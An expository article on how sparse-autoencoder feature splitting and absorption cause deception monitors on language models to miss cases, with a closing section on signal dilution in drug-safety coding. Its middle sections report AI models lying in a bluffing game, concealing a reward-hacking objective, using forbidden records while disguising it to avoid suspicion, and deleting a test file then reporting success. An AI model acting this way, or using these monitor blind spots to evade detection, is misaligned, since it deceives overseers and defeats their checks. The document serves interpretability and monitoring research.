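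Small blocks can also cause feature hedging. When an SAE has too few latents for all the concepts in its data, a latent's direction may include part of a correlated concept's direction because the mixture lowers the average reconstruction error. If a block has room for only one latent, and the child is present in a fifth of the parent's cases, as in the toy experiment, the direction with the lowest average squared error is about $p + 0.24c$ instead of $p$, ignoring the sparsity penalty. This latent still fires on every case of the parent. But if the second concept in such a mixture sometimes occurs without the first, the latent will also fire weakly on those cases. For a monitor, absorption mainly causes missed cases, while hedging of this kind would mainly cause false alarms. For example, a deception latent that had mixed in some of the direction for crime fiction would fire weakly on crime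 fiction that involved no deception.

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach, adding a loss term that pushes the latents' decoder directions towards being perpendicular. In the example with equal strengths, the merged direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $p$, so the term penalises it, but adds no penalty for the separate directions $p$ and $c$. The method should have less effect on a strong child such as "short", whose direction overlaps little with the parent's even when absorption is complete.

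Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, argue that the trouble lies in charging for sparsity one token at a time. Their method adds a charge over a whole batch of tokens. For each latent it finds the latent with the most similar decoder direction, takes the root of the sum of squared outputs across the batch for each of the two, and adds the results. The toy frequencies show why this helps. In 100 samples, 20 contain the parent alone and 5 contain both concepts. The ordinary L1 penalty is 30 for the tidy arrangement and 27.1 for the absorbed one, so it favours absorption. The batch charge reverses the order:

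$$\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} \approx 7.24 \ \text{(tidy)}, \qquad \sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} \approx 7.63 \ \text{(absorbed)}.$$

The method also multiplies the penalty by the squared cosine similarity of the two latents, so it does not penalize unrelated latents. The researchers prove that the penalty discourages absorption under a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorbing pairs they examined.

Jin and colleagues also ran the most useful comparison of these designs so far. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents, about 100 of which fire per token, and used the SAEBench code to score them on the first-letter task. The baseline, Batch TopK, keeps the strongest outputs across a batch and has no protection against absorption. In the last column, a reconstruction score of 1 means replacing the activation with its reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 means the replacement harms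 them as much as deleting the activation.

| SAE design | Absorption, Gemma-2-2B | Absorption, Llama-3-8B | Absorption, Qwen3-8B | Reconstruction, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.007 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.003 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.002 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 0.960 |

All three designs reduced absorption by more than half on Gemma, but none removed it. Matryoshka had lower absorption than C²R on Gemma and Llama in the paper's figures, although the text describes C²R as the best. The Gemma figures are averages over five training runs, and the ranges for OrtSAE and C²R overlap, so the order of those two is uncertain.

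Absorption varies more between models than between designs. With the same method at the same layer, the unprotected SAE's absorption score was about twenty times higher on Llama than on Qwen. The paper doesn't explain this difference. An operator therefore can't use one model's absorption score to estimate another's.

The lower scores come with modest drawbacks in these tests. Jin and colleagues describe Matryoshka as sacrificing reconstruction, but the loss on Gemma is 0.002, and at a later layer of the same model it reconstructed slightly better than the baseline. Karvonen and colleagues also found Matryoshka somewhat worse at reconstruction than the best designs, and its advantage on several tests often disappeared when more than 200 latents fired per token. In OrtSAE, 4.6% of latents were dead, meaning they never fired, compared with about 0.1% in the baseline.

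A stronger penalty reduces absorption further but also worsens reconstruction. When Jin and colleagues doubled the penalty's weight, absorption fell from 0.059 to 0.043, and the reconstruction score dropped from 0.963 to 0.952. When they applied the penalty to all pairs of latents instead of only the most similar ones, absorption fell to 0.026 and the reconstruction score to 0.944. The researchers acknowledge that the method may also merge distinct concepts whose directions are fairly similar. A monitor would work less well if the method merged, say, lying and being mistaken.

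A more direct remedy is to prevent a specific latent from firing in place of a general one. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) arranges latents in a tree and lets each child latent fire only when its parent fires. In tests on GPT-2 Small with about 24,000 latents, absorption was about as low as in Matryoshka SAEs, and lower when the dictionary was small. The main drawback is that many latents are dead, because a latent attached to an unsuitable parent gets few chances to fire. The rule also covers only parent-child pairs, so a latent elsewhere in the tree could presumably still absorb a parent's direction.

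Cao and colleagues also tested a Matching Pursuit SAE, designed to capture hierarchies of concepts. It gave the best reconstructions of the SAEs compared, but had significantly worse absorption than a plain TopK SAE.

The same paper shows that checking which latents fire together can misidentify parent and child latents. One latent that fired mainly on words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", also fired weakly whenever another latent responded to "Republican" or "Democrat". Judged by joint firing alone, the time latent would count as a parent of the political one. To avoid such errors, Cao and colleagues also require both decoder directions to point towards the child concept.

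### When the general latent replaces the specific ones

Some papers use "absorption" for nearly the opposite effect. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean that several child concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, collapse into one shared direction for fruit. The general latent then fires on all the cases and the specific latents disappear.

Their calculation shows when this pays. Suppose that $k$ children are active at once, that each adds the shared direction plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$, and that every firing latent costs $\lambda$. Representing each child separately costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. Using the shared direction alone costs $\lambda$ for one latent plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The second is cheaper when

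$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty for firing must be at least 2 if two children are active, and at least 1.25 if five are. With only one child active, the shared direction alone never gives a lower loss. In simulations with artificial data, the switch came within 15% of the predicted penalty in all 30 settings the researchers tried.

This kind of collapse affects a monitor differently from the "short" case. A general deception latent that replaced all the specific ones would have good recall, but an operator who wanted to detect only falsified test results would also get alarms for every other kind of deception. Operators comparing published absorption figures should check which of the two meanings of absorption each paper uses, because a low figure under one doesn't imply a low figure under the other.

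### From spelling to deception

All the absorption scores for language models in the comparisons above come from spelling tasks. Spelling is well suited to measuring absorption because a short program can label every token in the vocabulary without error, and because the hierarchy is exact, since "short" always begins with S. Chanin and colleagues name deceptive behaviour as a case where absorption would matter, but they did not measure it there.

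The derivation doesn't depend on spelling. If an SAE has a general latent for deception and a specific one for falsified test results, and the second concept never occurs without the first, the SAE can likewise activate fewer latents by keeping the general one off for falsified test results. The latent that does fire there might have a label about software testing. The spelling results don't show whether this happens in practice.

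It is unclear how strict the hierarchies are. Flattery, for example, is often deceptive but can be sincere. In the toy variant where the child concept sometimes occurred without its parent, absorption was only partial, which suggests that loosely related concepts may weaken a general latent without silencing it. But that variant allowed only 5% exceptions and used four artificial concepts.

Dangerous cognition should also be far rarer than words that start with S. Jin and colleagues compared the absorption scores of the 26 letters with their frequency in an unprotected SAE for Gemma. Rare letters such as Q, J and X scored below 0.1, and common letters tended, if anything, to score higher. This is mildly reassuring, but even the rarest letter appears regularly in ordinary text, while a model may show a particular kind of deception only a handful of times in all of an SAE's training data.

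One could in principle calculate the SAEBench score for deception, since it needs only labelled examples and a probe. But the probe has to detect deception itself. If the labelled lies are all about money, the probe may learn a direction that partly represents money, and the score will measure how the SAE divides that mixture of deception and money among its latents.

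## What a monitor keyed to one latent misses

Splitting and absorption can both leave a latent that catches some kinds of deception well and others hardly at all. The recall of a monitor built on that latent then depends on the mix of cases. If kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of all lies, and the latent fires on a share $r_k$ of that kind, the recall is

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k.$$

Suppose a model tells 100 lies of three kinds, and the latent fires on 90% of kind A, 10% of kind B and none of kind C:

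| Kind of lie | Lies | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| B | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 48 | 52 |

The monitor's overall recall is 48%, but a developer who tests it only on kind A will report 90%. This mistake is easy to make because the developer may well have found the latent by looking for one that fires on kind A.

The alarms don't reveal the problem either. Of the 48 lies that the monitor catches, 45 are of kind A. An operator who studies only the alarms will conclude that 94% of the model's lies are of that kind, when the true share is half. Recall can also change even if the monitor stays the same. If 20% of the next model version's lies are of kind A, 30% of kind B and 50% of kind C, the same latent's recall drops to 21%. Testing each kind separately would show this, provided somebody has thought to include kind C in the test set.

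### Deception latents in a bluffing game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents labelled for deception fire when a model lies. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which a hidden leader wins by getting elected. The model receives a written history of five rounds in which it is the Fascist Leader. The rules forbid lying in speeches but state that nobody enforces this. In the sixth round, the other players demand to know whether the model is a Fascist or a Liberal, and it lies if it claims to be a Liberal.

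All 38 models the researchers tested lied at least once, though Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 trials. The researchers ran just 2 to 30 trials per model, and the prompt opens with an order to play "ruthlessly to win", so the result is weak evidence of how often models lie unprompted. But the researchers mainly needed clear lies to examine, and they got them from the game.

To examine the lies from the inside, they used Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. They searched the automatic labels of an SAE with about 16,000 latents for words such as "deception" and "manipulation", and checked whether the latents they found fired:

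| Latent | Automatic label | While the model lied |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Mostly dormant |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Mostly dormant |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Mostly dormant |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Mostly dormant |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Fired reliably |

The four dormant latents also did not fire on selected transcripts from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stockbroker and hid from its managers that it had used an insider tip. But Gemma was only reading those transcripts, so they test whether the latents respond to another model's lie.

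Latent 5665 looks like the better choice for a monitor, but the paper gives no firing rates and no result for honest play. The game's prompt is full of secret roles and hidden loyalties, and the latent may well respond to those. If so, it would also fire when a model admits to being the Fascist Leader.

The researchers then tried to stop the lying by steering, which means turning a latent up or down while the model writes. They steered more than 100 hand-picked latents in an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, covering deception and related topics such as identity and concealment. Turning down latents for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, but turning down any one deception latent didn't stop it from lying. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally did, but it also made the model's text badly incoherent. This is weak evidence that the concept is split across latents, because the incoherence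 alone could have stopped the lying.

Steering tests a detector only indirectly, because a latent can fire on every lie without causing any of them, and the effects of steering can be hard to interpret. In tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic steered a latent for unsafe and risky code while the model was searching for login credentials. The model searched less when the latent was turned down, because it did the task by ordinary means, and also when the latent was turned up moderately, because it refused to continue. Steering an unrelated latent can also change behavior. In a small experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, amplifying a latent for Japanese emoticons partly restored the model's accuracy when it had been instructed to answer badly.

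DeLeeuw and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted the responses into those that made the trade, those that found it but didn't make it, and refusals. They then compared each latent's average output between the trades and the refusals. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters in SAEs for both an 8B and a 70B model.

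The models and SAEs here differ from those in the Gemma test, and these latents separate trading from refusing to trade, while the game separates lying from honesty. So these results don't establish that the signal was there all along, spread over latents that nobody had labelled "deception". In the 8B model, the latents that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data", and responses that place an order naturally contain quantities, unlike refusals. The researchers call their findings preliminary and warn that they may not hold for other SAEs.

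### Forty-three latents for concealment

An independent researcher made a larger comparison, using a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in an automated scorer and to conceal this objective. The data consisted of 3,573 prompts, each with a dishonest response that conceals the objective and an honest one that confesses it. The researcher fed the responses to the model without their prompts, averaged the layer 50 activations over all the tokens of each response, and passed each average through an SAE with 65,536 latents.

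With so many latents, some will differ between the two groups by chance. The researcher therefore counted a difference only if its p-value was below 0.05 divided by 65,536, or about $7.6 \times 10^{-7}$. Forty-three latents passed, and they fired more strongly for concealment than for confession. (One of the latents listed as passing has a p-value of $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$, so the exact count is doubtful.)

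Two of the 43 latents respond to habits of evasive writing that honest answers can share. Latent 6725 fires on stock phrases in which a chatbot describes itself as an AI language model designed to help, and latent 53054 fires on replies that praise the question and then drift away from it. The researcher also ran the original Llama, which had no deceptive training, on the same responses. Latent 53054 still showed half the difference, so part of the signal comes from the wording. Latent 33404 showed almost no difference in the original model, so wording alone can't easily explain its difference in the deceptively trained one.

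A latent can pass a strict significance test and still make a poor alarm. With 3,573 responses in each group, a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations is enough to pass. At that difference, an alarm set to flag 2% of confessions would catch only 2.6% of concealments if the latent's outputs followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. For latent 6725, which had the smallest p-value of those listed, the same calculation gives 3.7%. Real latent outputs are mostly zeros and don't follow a bell curve, so these figures are only a rough guide.

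The effect disappeared when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation instead of the response alone. An SAE's threshold can contribute to this. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 1.0, and its $z$, the value before the threshold, is 3 on each of the 100 tokens of the response and 0 on the 900 tokens before it. Averaging activations also averages $z$. The average is 3 over the response, so the latent fires, but only 0.3 over the conversation, so it outputs zero. This is signal dilution by mixing, in which the evidence is intact but unrelated tokens outweigh it. A monitor that takes the latent's maximum over all tokens would get 3 in both cases.

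Truncation may be another reason. The researcher's published code cuts each text after 512 tokens. If the full conversations went through the same step, this may have removed some of the responses entirely.

### Why a latent may not fire

A deception latent can output zero during a lie for at least six reasons, which call for different remedies. For example, adding latents to the monitor would help if the concept is split across several latents, but not if the SAE failed to capture the information.

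A linear probe trained on labelled lies can narrow the search, because its score divides exactly into contributions from the latents and a remainder. If $w$ is the probe's direction and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, then

$$w \cdot h = \sum_i f_i(h)\,(d_i \cdot w) + w \cdot (h - \hat{h}).$$

The last term comes from the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Suppose a lie raises the probe's score by 10 compared with a matched honest answer. The latent labelled "deception" contributes 0, a latent for software testing contributes 5, a latent for secrecy contributes 1, and the reconstruction error contributes 4. A monitor on the deception latent would pick up none of this signal, and even one that reads every latent could pick up at most 6 of the 10.

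The probe is the starting point for most of the tests that would tell the six explanations apart:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Splitting | A k-sparse probe improves as it gains latents, and each added latent fires on a different kind of lie |
| Absorption | The latent fires on most lies, but for one specific kind another latent supplies the probe's direction, and the model depends on that component |
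| Wrong label | The latent fires on honest text about deception but not on lies that never mention it |
| Concept missing from the dictionary | No small set of latents matches the probe, but a larger SAE, or one trained on more examples of lying, has a latent that does |
| Information in the reconstruction error | The probe works on $h$ and on $h - \hat{h}$ but fails on $\hat{h}$ |
| Model doesn't represent the behaviour as deception | A probe trained on ordinary lies fails here, although a probe trained on this behaviour can tell it from honest conduct |

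More than one explanation for a miss can hold at once. For instance, a concept missing from the dictionary will often end up in the reconstruction error. Information can also end up there when the right latent exists but its $z$ falls just short of the threshold, since the latent then adds nothing to the reconstruction. The operator could detect this by reading $z$ directly, and could then set an alarm on $z$ instead of on the latent's output.

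Splitting and absorption are hard to tell apart because in both cases other latents carry the signal. The toy example of absorption suggests an extra check. In that example, the parent latent is inactive only because its encoder subtracts the child's direction $c$, so removing $c$ from the activation makes it fire again. If a latent instead covers only one part of a split concept, a similar removal should not make it fire on the other parts. This check is based on the toy geometry and would need testing on a real SAE.

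The last explanation in the table, and the most awkward for a monitor's designer, is that a model in the bluffing game may represent its speech as good play, since it is following an order to win a game where everyone expects lies. A probe's failure on the game would be consistent with this explanation but wouldn't prove it, because the probe's training examples might have been too narrow, or it might read the wrong layer.

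DeLeeuw and colleagues ran none of these tests. They suggest that the labels may be inaccurate, or that deception arises from computations spread too widely to show up in single latents. The labels give some reason for doubt, since "misinformation in news contexts" and "falsehoods in political speech" describe topics a text might discuss, and a player who falsely claims to be a Liberal isn't discussing either. The comparison of concealment and confession found small differences in many latents. Splitting would produce this pattern, but so would a few writing habits that often occur together in evasive answers. Neither study established that signal dilution was the reason a latent failed to activate.

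### Latents in Anthropic's system cards

Companies describe how they tested a new model in a document called a system card. Several of Anthropic's 2026 cards report the use of latents. In February Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" SAE latents, among other methods, while assessing Claude Opus 4.6. By April it was using them to monitor transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos Preview.

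That monitor tracked a set of latents. Anthropic started with a list of concepts that included deception, reward hacking, unsafe behaviour and distress. For each concept, an automated process built pairs of contrasting examples and used them to find matching latents, which is more reliable than searching labels for a keyword. Researchers added other latents that had stood out in individual transcripts. The monitor took the latents' maximum activation on each sampled transcript and flagged the transcript if that value was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying clusters.

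The flagged cases suggest why one latent labelled "deception" wouldn't have been enough. When the model searched the file system for the criteria used to score its work, a latent for strategic manipulation fired. When it lacked a tool for deleting files and emptied them instead, a latent for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing fired.

One act can also involve many latents in turn. In another transcript, which Anthropic examined separately, the model had orders not to read certain database records but came across the answer to its task in them. It submitted that answer and widened the margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Latents for cheating and for having privileged information fired when the answer appeared. A latent for rationalising theft fired while the model reasoned that it had come across the answer unintentionally, and latents for avoiding suspicion fired while it adjusted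 the margin. These examples are hand-picked, though, and transcripts that a monitor has flagged can't show how many others it missed.

Anthropic also drew a conclusion from latents that didn't fire. The model had found the answer through a database query that was too broad, and no worrying latent was active while it wrote that query. Anthropic took this as a sign that the query was an accident. This alone would be weak evidence, since latents can fail to fire for many other reasons. The conclusion is more plausible here because the latents for cheating fired a few steps later in the same transcript, so the SAE evidently had latents for the relevant concepts.

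Latents play a smaller part in later system cards. For Claude Mythos 5, in June, Anthropic trained probes for concerns such as dishonesty and reward hacking and ran them on every transcript during most of the model's post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Probes can also catch problems under unexpected names, as when one for boredom flagged a case of reward hacking. For Claude Opus 5, in July, Anthropic relied on a natural language autoencoder, which translates a single activation into a short description in words. A Claude-based investigator applied it to transcripts that behavioural monitors had already flagged. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the same approach, and its section on the model's internals doesn't mention latents. This change doesn't prove that latents detected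 less, since a company might prefer another tool because it is easier to use or covers more concepts.

In one case, however, latents missed a signal that another tool found. During training, Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file after being told not to modify any test files, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. An early version of the tool that translates activations into words suggested that the model was thinking about a grader on roughly 10% of tokens. Anthropic found a latent for knowingly breaking rules that fired during the deletion, but none for awareness of a grader. It suspected that its SAE was too small to have learned one.

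Anthropic again tried and failed to measure grader awareness with SAEs, this time in a version of Mythos 5. It also compared activations with directions that were each computed from a pair of prompts. In one pair, for example, the first prompt says the assistant is writing code and the second adds that it will be graded. Activations aligned more closely with these directions in transcripts where the natural language autoencoder had indicated grader awareness. The autoencoder sometimes invents details, but the agreement between the two methods makes it less likely that the model had no representation of the grader.

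Anthropic offers two explanations: its SAEs may lack latents for grader awareness, or its way of interpreting latents may be inadequate. It links both to grader awareness being "a complex, compositional concept", one built from simpler concepts. If so, the signal might be spread across latents for, say, exams, software tests and pleasing a reader, none of which a search for "grader" would find. Anthropic didn't report testing this, but one way would be to train a k-sparse probe on the transcripts that the other tools had marked.

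## How fine coding hides side effects of drugs

Drug-safety analysts screen for side effects using a ratio calculated from four counts of reports. Dilution is easier to study in drug reports than in a language model because anyone can calculate how splitting a term or merging it with others changes the ratio.

### How analysts look for a signal

Spontaneous reports don't show how many people took a drug, so analysts can't use them to calculate how often it causes an event. Instead they check whether the event makes up a larger share of the drug's reports than of other drugs' reports, which is called disproportionality. For each pair of a drug and an event, they sort all the reports in the database into a two-by-two table:

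| | Event of interest | Other events only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | $A$ | $B$ | $A+B$ |
| All other drugs | $C$ | $D$ | $C+D$ |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the first share by the second:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A/(A+B)}{C/(C+D)}.$$

If 2% of a drug's reports mention a rash, and 1% of the reports for other drugs do, the PRR is 2. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

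$$\text{ROR} = \frac{A/B}{C/D} = \frac{AD}{BC}.$$

The two ratios are nearly equal for a rare event, because $B$ is then almost as large as $A+B$ and $D$ is almost as large as $C+D$.

The information component (IC) compares the observed count $A$ with $E$, the count that analysts would expect if the drug and the event were unrelated. With $N$ reports in total,

$$\text{IC} = \log_2 \frac{A}{E}, \qquad E = \frac{(A+B)(A+C)}{N}.$$

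The IC is 0 when there are as many reports as expected, 1 when there are twice as many, and 2 when there are four times as many.

All three measures are unreliable when counts are small. If $E$ is 0.01, a single report gives an observed-to-expected ratio of 100. CIOMS's *Practical Aspects of Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (2010) explains the usual remedy, called shrinkage. The analyst takes a weighted average of the observed ratio and a neutral value of about 1, and the observed ratio gains weight as reports accumulate. A simple version adds 0.5 to both counts:

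$$\text{IC}_{\text{shrunk}} = \log_2 \frac{A + 0.5}{E + 0.5}.$$

The single report now gives a ratio of 2.9 instead of 100, while 100 reports against an expected count of 1 still give 67.

Analysts then need a threshold. A common rule accepts a pair as a signal if its PRR is at least 2, its chi-square is at least 4, and there are at least 3 reports. Chi-square measures how far the four counts depart from what chance alone would produce:

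$$\chi^2 = \frac{N(AD - BC)^2}{(A+B)(C+D)(A+C)(B+D)}.$$

If the drug and the event are unrelated, this statistic exceeds 4 a little less than 5% of the time. *Evaluation of pitolisant, sodium oxybate, solriamfetol, and modafinil* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied this rule, and similar rules for the other measures, to FDA reports on four narcolepsy drugs. The rules for the ROR and the IC both required at least three reports. The ROR's 95% confidence interval also had to be entirely above 1, and the IC had to be more than two standard deviations above 0.

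A signal is a reason to read the reports, but it doesn't prove that the drug caused the event. In an early test on British reports for 15 newly marketed drugs, the PRR rule produced 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease, and 17% needed further investigation.

The thresholds are conventions, and CIOMS notes that there is no gold standard. *Data Mining in Drug Safety* searched the literature and found 41 published analyses with a clear threshold. Those that used the PRR set its threshold at 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0, and only some also required a chi-square of 4.

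### Twelve reports under six terms

Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 are for a new drug. Twelve of the 1,000 describe the same condition, but coders have split them evenly among six preferred terms. The other 99,000 reports are for other drugs, and 396 of them describe the condition. Coders have split these evenly among the same six terms.

For each term, the drug has 2 reports in 1,000 and the other drugs have 66 in 99,000, so the PRR is 3.0. No term passes, because each has only two reports and a chi-square of 2.6. If the analyst counts the six terms as one event, the PRR is still 3.0, but the group passes because it has 12 reports and a chi-square of 15.6.

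The analyst could also make the group too broad by including unrelated terms that appear in 3% of every drug's reports. If no report has both the condition and an unrelated term, the group gains 30 reports for the new drug and 2,970 for the other drugs. The PRR falls to 1.24 and the signal disappears, although the group now includes 42 of the new drug's reports.

| What the analyst counts | Drug, of 1,000 | Others, of 99,000 | PRR | Chi-square | Lower limit of ROR | Signal |
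|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the six terms | 2 | 66 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.73 | No |
| All six terms | 12 | 396 | 3.0 | 15.6 | 1.70 | Yes |
| Six terms plus unrelated ones | 42 | 3,366 | 1.24 | 1.9 | 0.91 | No |

The ROR rule gives the same three results. Splitting hides the condition by reducing the count, though the ratio stays the same. Lumping raises the count but hides the condition by pulling the ratio towards 1.

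Shrinkage makes the effect of splitting a group into separate terms slightly worse. Without shrinkage, the IC is 1.56 for both a single term and the whole group. With the simple version above, it falls to 1.08 for the single term but only to 1.45 for the group.

The even split is the worst case for the analyst. If one of the twelve reports moved to a neighbouring term, that term would have three reports, a PRR of 4.5 and a chi-square of 7.8, and it would pass. Real reports rarely fall so evenly, so with twelve cases at least one of the six terms would almost always pass. Splitting does more harm when there are few cases. When the drug had only 500 reports and six cases, the group would already have passed, with a chi-square of 7.9. But if those six reports fell on the six terms at random, there would be a 63% chance that no term had three reports.

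Splitting is therefore more likely to delay a signal than to hide it permanently. CIOMS asks how many false signals are worth accepting to detect a real case of drug-induced kidney inflammation six months earlier, and reports no consensus on this trade-off.

CIOMS tracks the IC for back pain in people taking the painkiller suprofen. The first report arrived in late 1983, when the database held only 46 reports for the drug. When the third arrived in late 1985, the lower limit of the IC's interval rose above zero, which analysts could have treated as a signal. If a coder had filed one of the three reports under a different term, such as flank pain, the signal would not have appeared until another report arrived.

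Small counts are normal in such databases. CIOMS describes one with about 15,000 drug names and 16,000 preferred terms. This gives 240 million possible pairs, most with few or no reports.

The effect of lumping follows from a short formula. Let $p$ be the share of other drugs' reports that describe the condition, $r$ the PRR for the condition alone, and $u$ the share of every drug's reports that have only the unrelated terms. Then

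$$\text{PRR} = \frac{rp + u}{p + u}.$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.4% and $r$ is 3, so the PRR falls to the threshold of 2 when $u$ reaches 0.4%, making the unrelated terms as common as the condition. It takes more noise to hide a stronger effect. With $r = 10$, the PRR stays above 2 until the unrelated terms are eight times as common as the condition.

One common term can be enough to hide a signal. CIOMS gives the example of neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a rare and dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs that includes high fever. If the analyst's group of terms includes "pyrexia" (fever), the signal may vanish, because fever has so many other causes. CIOMS calls this a dilemma, since analysts often don't know exactly what a new problem is when they have to choose the terms.

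When analysts group terms, they should count a patient's report once, even if it carries two of the six terms. Otherwise a detailed report would count for more than a brief one. In 1974, when the statistician David Finney proposed the method now known as the PRR, he asked for counts of cases or reports instead of drug-reaction combinations.

Other drugs can hide a side effect even when the terms are well chosen, a problem called masking. CIOMS describes a drug that accounts for 10% of all reports but 60% of the reports of agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells. If that drug stays in the comparison group, it raises the share of agranulocytosis reports against which every other drug is compared. Removing it leaves 40% of the cases in 90% of the reports, so the PRR of any other drug rises by a factor of about 2.25, for example from 1.5 to about 3.4. Grouping terms doesn't solve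 masking, and could make it worse if an added term is a common side effect of some widely reported drug.

### More terms than before

MedDRA has more terms than the vocabularies it replaced. Schroll and colleagues describe a 2002 study that looked for MedDRA equivalents of about a sixth of the preferred terms in WHO-ART, an older World Health Organization vocabulary. It matched 315 WHO-ART terms with 943 MedDRA terms, about three for each. MedDRA divides some concepts much further. "Pain", as used in the official product information for a sample of ten drugs, corresponded to 168 MedDRA terms, and "infection" to several hundred.

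The threefold increase overstates how widely real reports are spread across terms, because a given set of reports uses only some of the terms available. When researchers coded the same trial data in both vocabularies, they used 214 terms in WHO-ART and 312 in MedDRA, about 46% more. Coding another trial took 169 terms in COSTART, an American vocabulary, and 267 in MedDRA, 58% more. The list of the ten most common adverse events in that trial also changed substantially, although the patients' symptoms were the same.

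The extra terms made coding more accurate. In the COSTART comparison, coders found an exact or acceptable match for 90% of events in MedDRA and 62% in COSTART. *A case report* (Alecu, Bousquet and Jaulent, 2008) points out that analysts also need links between similar terms, or the data become too sparse. WHO-ART didn't provide good links either, because analysts had to choose between very small groups at its middle level (about four terms on average) and very large ones at its top level (about 58).

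Schroll and colleagues conclude that MedDRA seems to have made harms harder to detect statistically. The figures make this plausible, but they are counts of terms, and none of these comparisons counted the side effects that analysts missed because reports were split across several terms.

Splitting reports of a common side effect across several terms may do little harm. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* (Proestel, Popat and colleagues, 2025) uses insomnia as an example. If one doctor writes "insomnia" and another "trouble falling asleep", coders will probably file the first under Insomnia and the second under Initial insomnia, and a table of separate terms will understate how common insomnia is. But when Zhou and colleagues screened reports for the narcolepsy drug pitolisant, insomnia, initial insomnia and middle insomnia each produced a strong signal,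 so the split didn't hide the problem.

Moving up MedDRA's hierarchy doesn't always bring related terms together. Proestel and colleagues point out that its system organ classes put lethargy under nervous system disorders, listlessness under psychiatric disorders and fatigue under general disorders. To count them together, an analyst needs a group that cuts across the hierarchy, such as a standardised MedDRA query or one of the FDA's own custom queries.

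### When coders disagree

Fine terms also give coders more chances to disagree. Schroll and colleagues searched for studies that measured this in clinical trials and found only one. In that study, two experienced coders who were using MedDRA for the first time independently coded 260 events. They chose different preferred terms for 32 events (12%). Higher in the hierarchy, they disagreed on only about 5%, so more than half of the disagreements were between related terms. Among the events that the coders had found easy, a medical committee judged 8% of the codes inaccurate.

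These percentages come from only two coders, both new to the dictionary, and may not hold for others. The effect of coding errors depends on their type as well as their frequency. If coders miss the same fraction of cases for every drug, the count falls but the ratio stays the same, as when a term is split. If they wrongly file unrelated events under a term, the ratio moves towards 1, as when terms are lumped together.

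A split can also develop over time, because the dictionary changes. *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025) describes two regular releases a year. The release of 1 March 2020 had no terms for COVID-19, and a special release in April added 68. Reports coded in between must have gone under other terms, so an analyst who searched only for the new ones would have missed them. Existing terms are also reassigned. Schroll and colleagues cite a comparison of versions 5.0 and 6.1 in which 38 of 436 lowest level terms (9%) had changed their preferred term, their system organ class or both.

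### Paroxetine and "emotional lability"

The best-known example of misleading codes comes from a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. The first report of the trial called the drug "generally well tolerated". But "emotional lability", a term for unstable moods, was more common in the paroxetine group than expected. When the FDA and independent experts examined the cases, they found that the term had been used only for patients with suicidal tendencies. Other suicidal patients had been coded as having "aggression" or "exacerbation of depression".

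The cases were split over at least three terms, and none of the three names mentioned suicide. A search of the results for "suicide" would have missed these cases, and a search of an SAE's labels can fail in the same way. The miscoding looked deliberate to Schroll and colleagues, so the case doesn't show how often honest coders make such errors. Still, readers of the published tables had little chance of noticing the problem, because they could learn what each term stood for only from the original descriptions.

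In March 2005 guidance on assessing a drug's risks before it goes on sale, the FDA warned about the same miscoding. It asked companies to look for descriptions of serious events that coders had translated into milder terms, such as suicidal thoughts recorded as emotional lability. It also gave the example of a swollen face, which suggests an allergic reaction, recorded only as "edema" (swelling).

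The guidance also warns that even honest coding can obscure a signal, either by splitting related events or by lumping different ones together. If a company lists swollen feet, swelling of the limbs and general swelling as separate events, it may miss that the drug causes fluid retention. If it counts toxic megacolon, a life-threatening swelling of the bowel, as constipation, the many harmless cases may hide the few dangerous ones. Combining breathlessness, cough, wheezing and inflammation of the lung's lining gives a more sensitive but less specific measure of lung damage than any one term.

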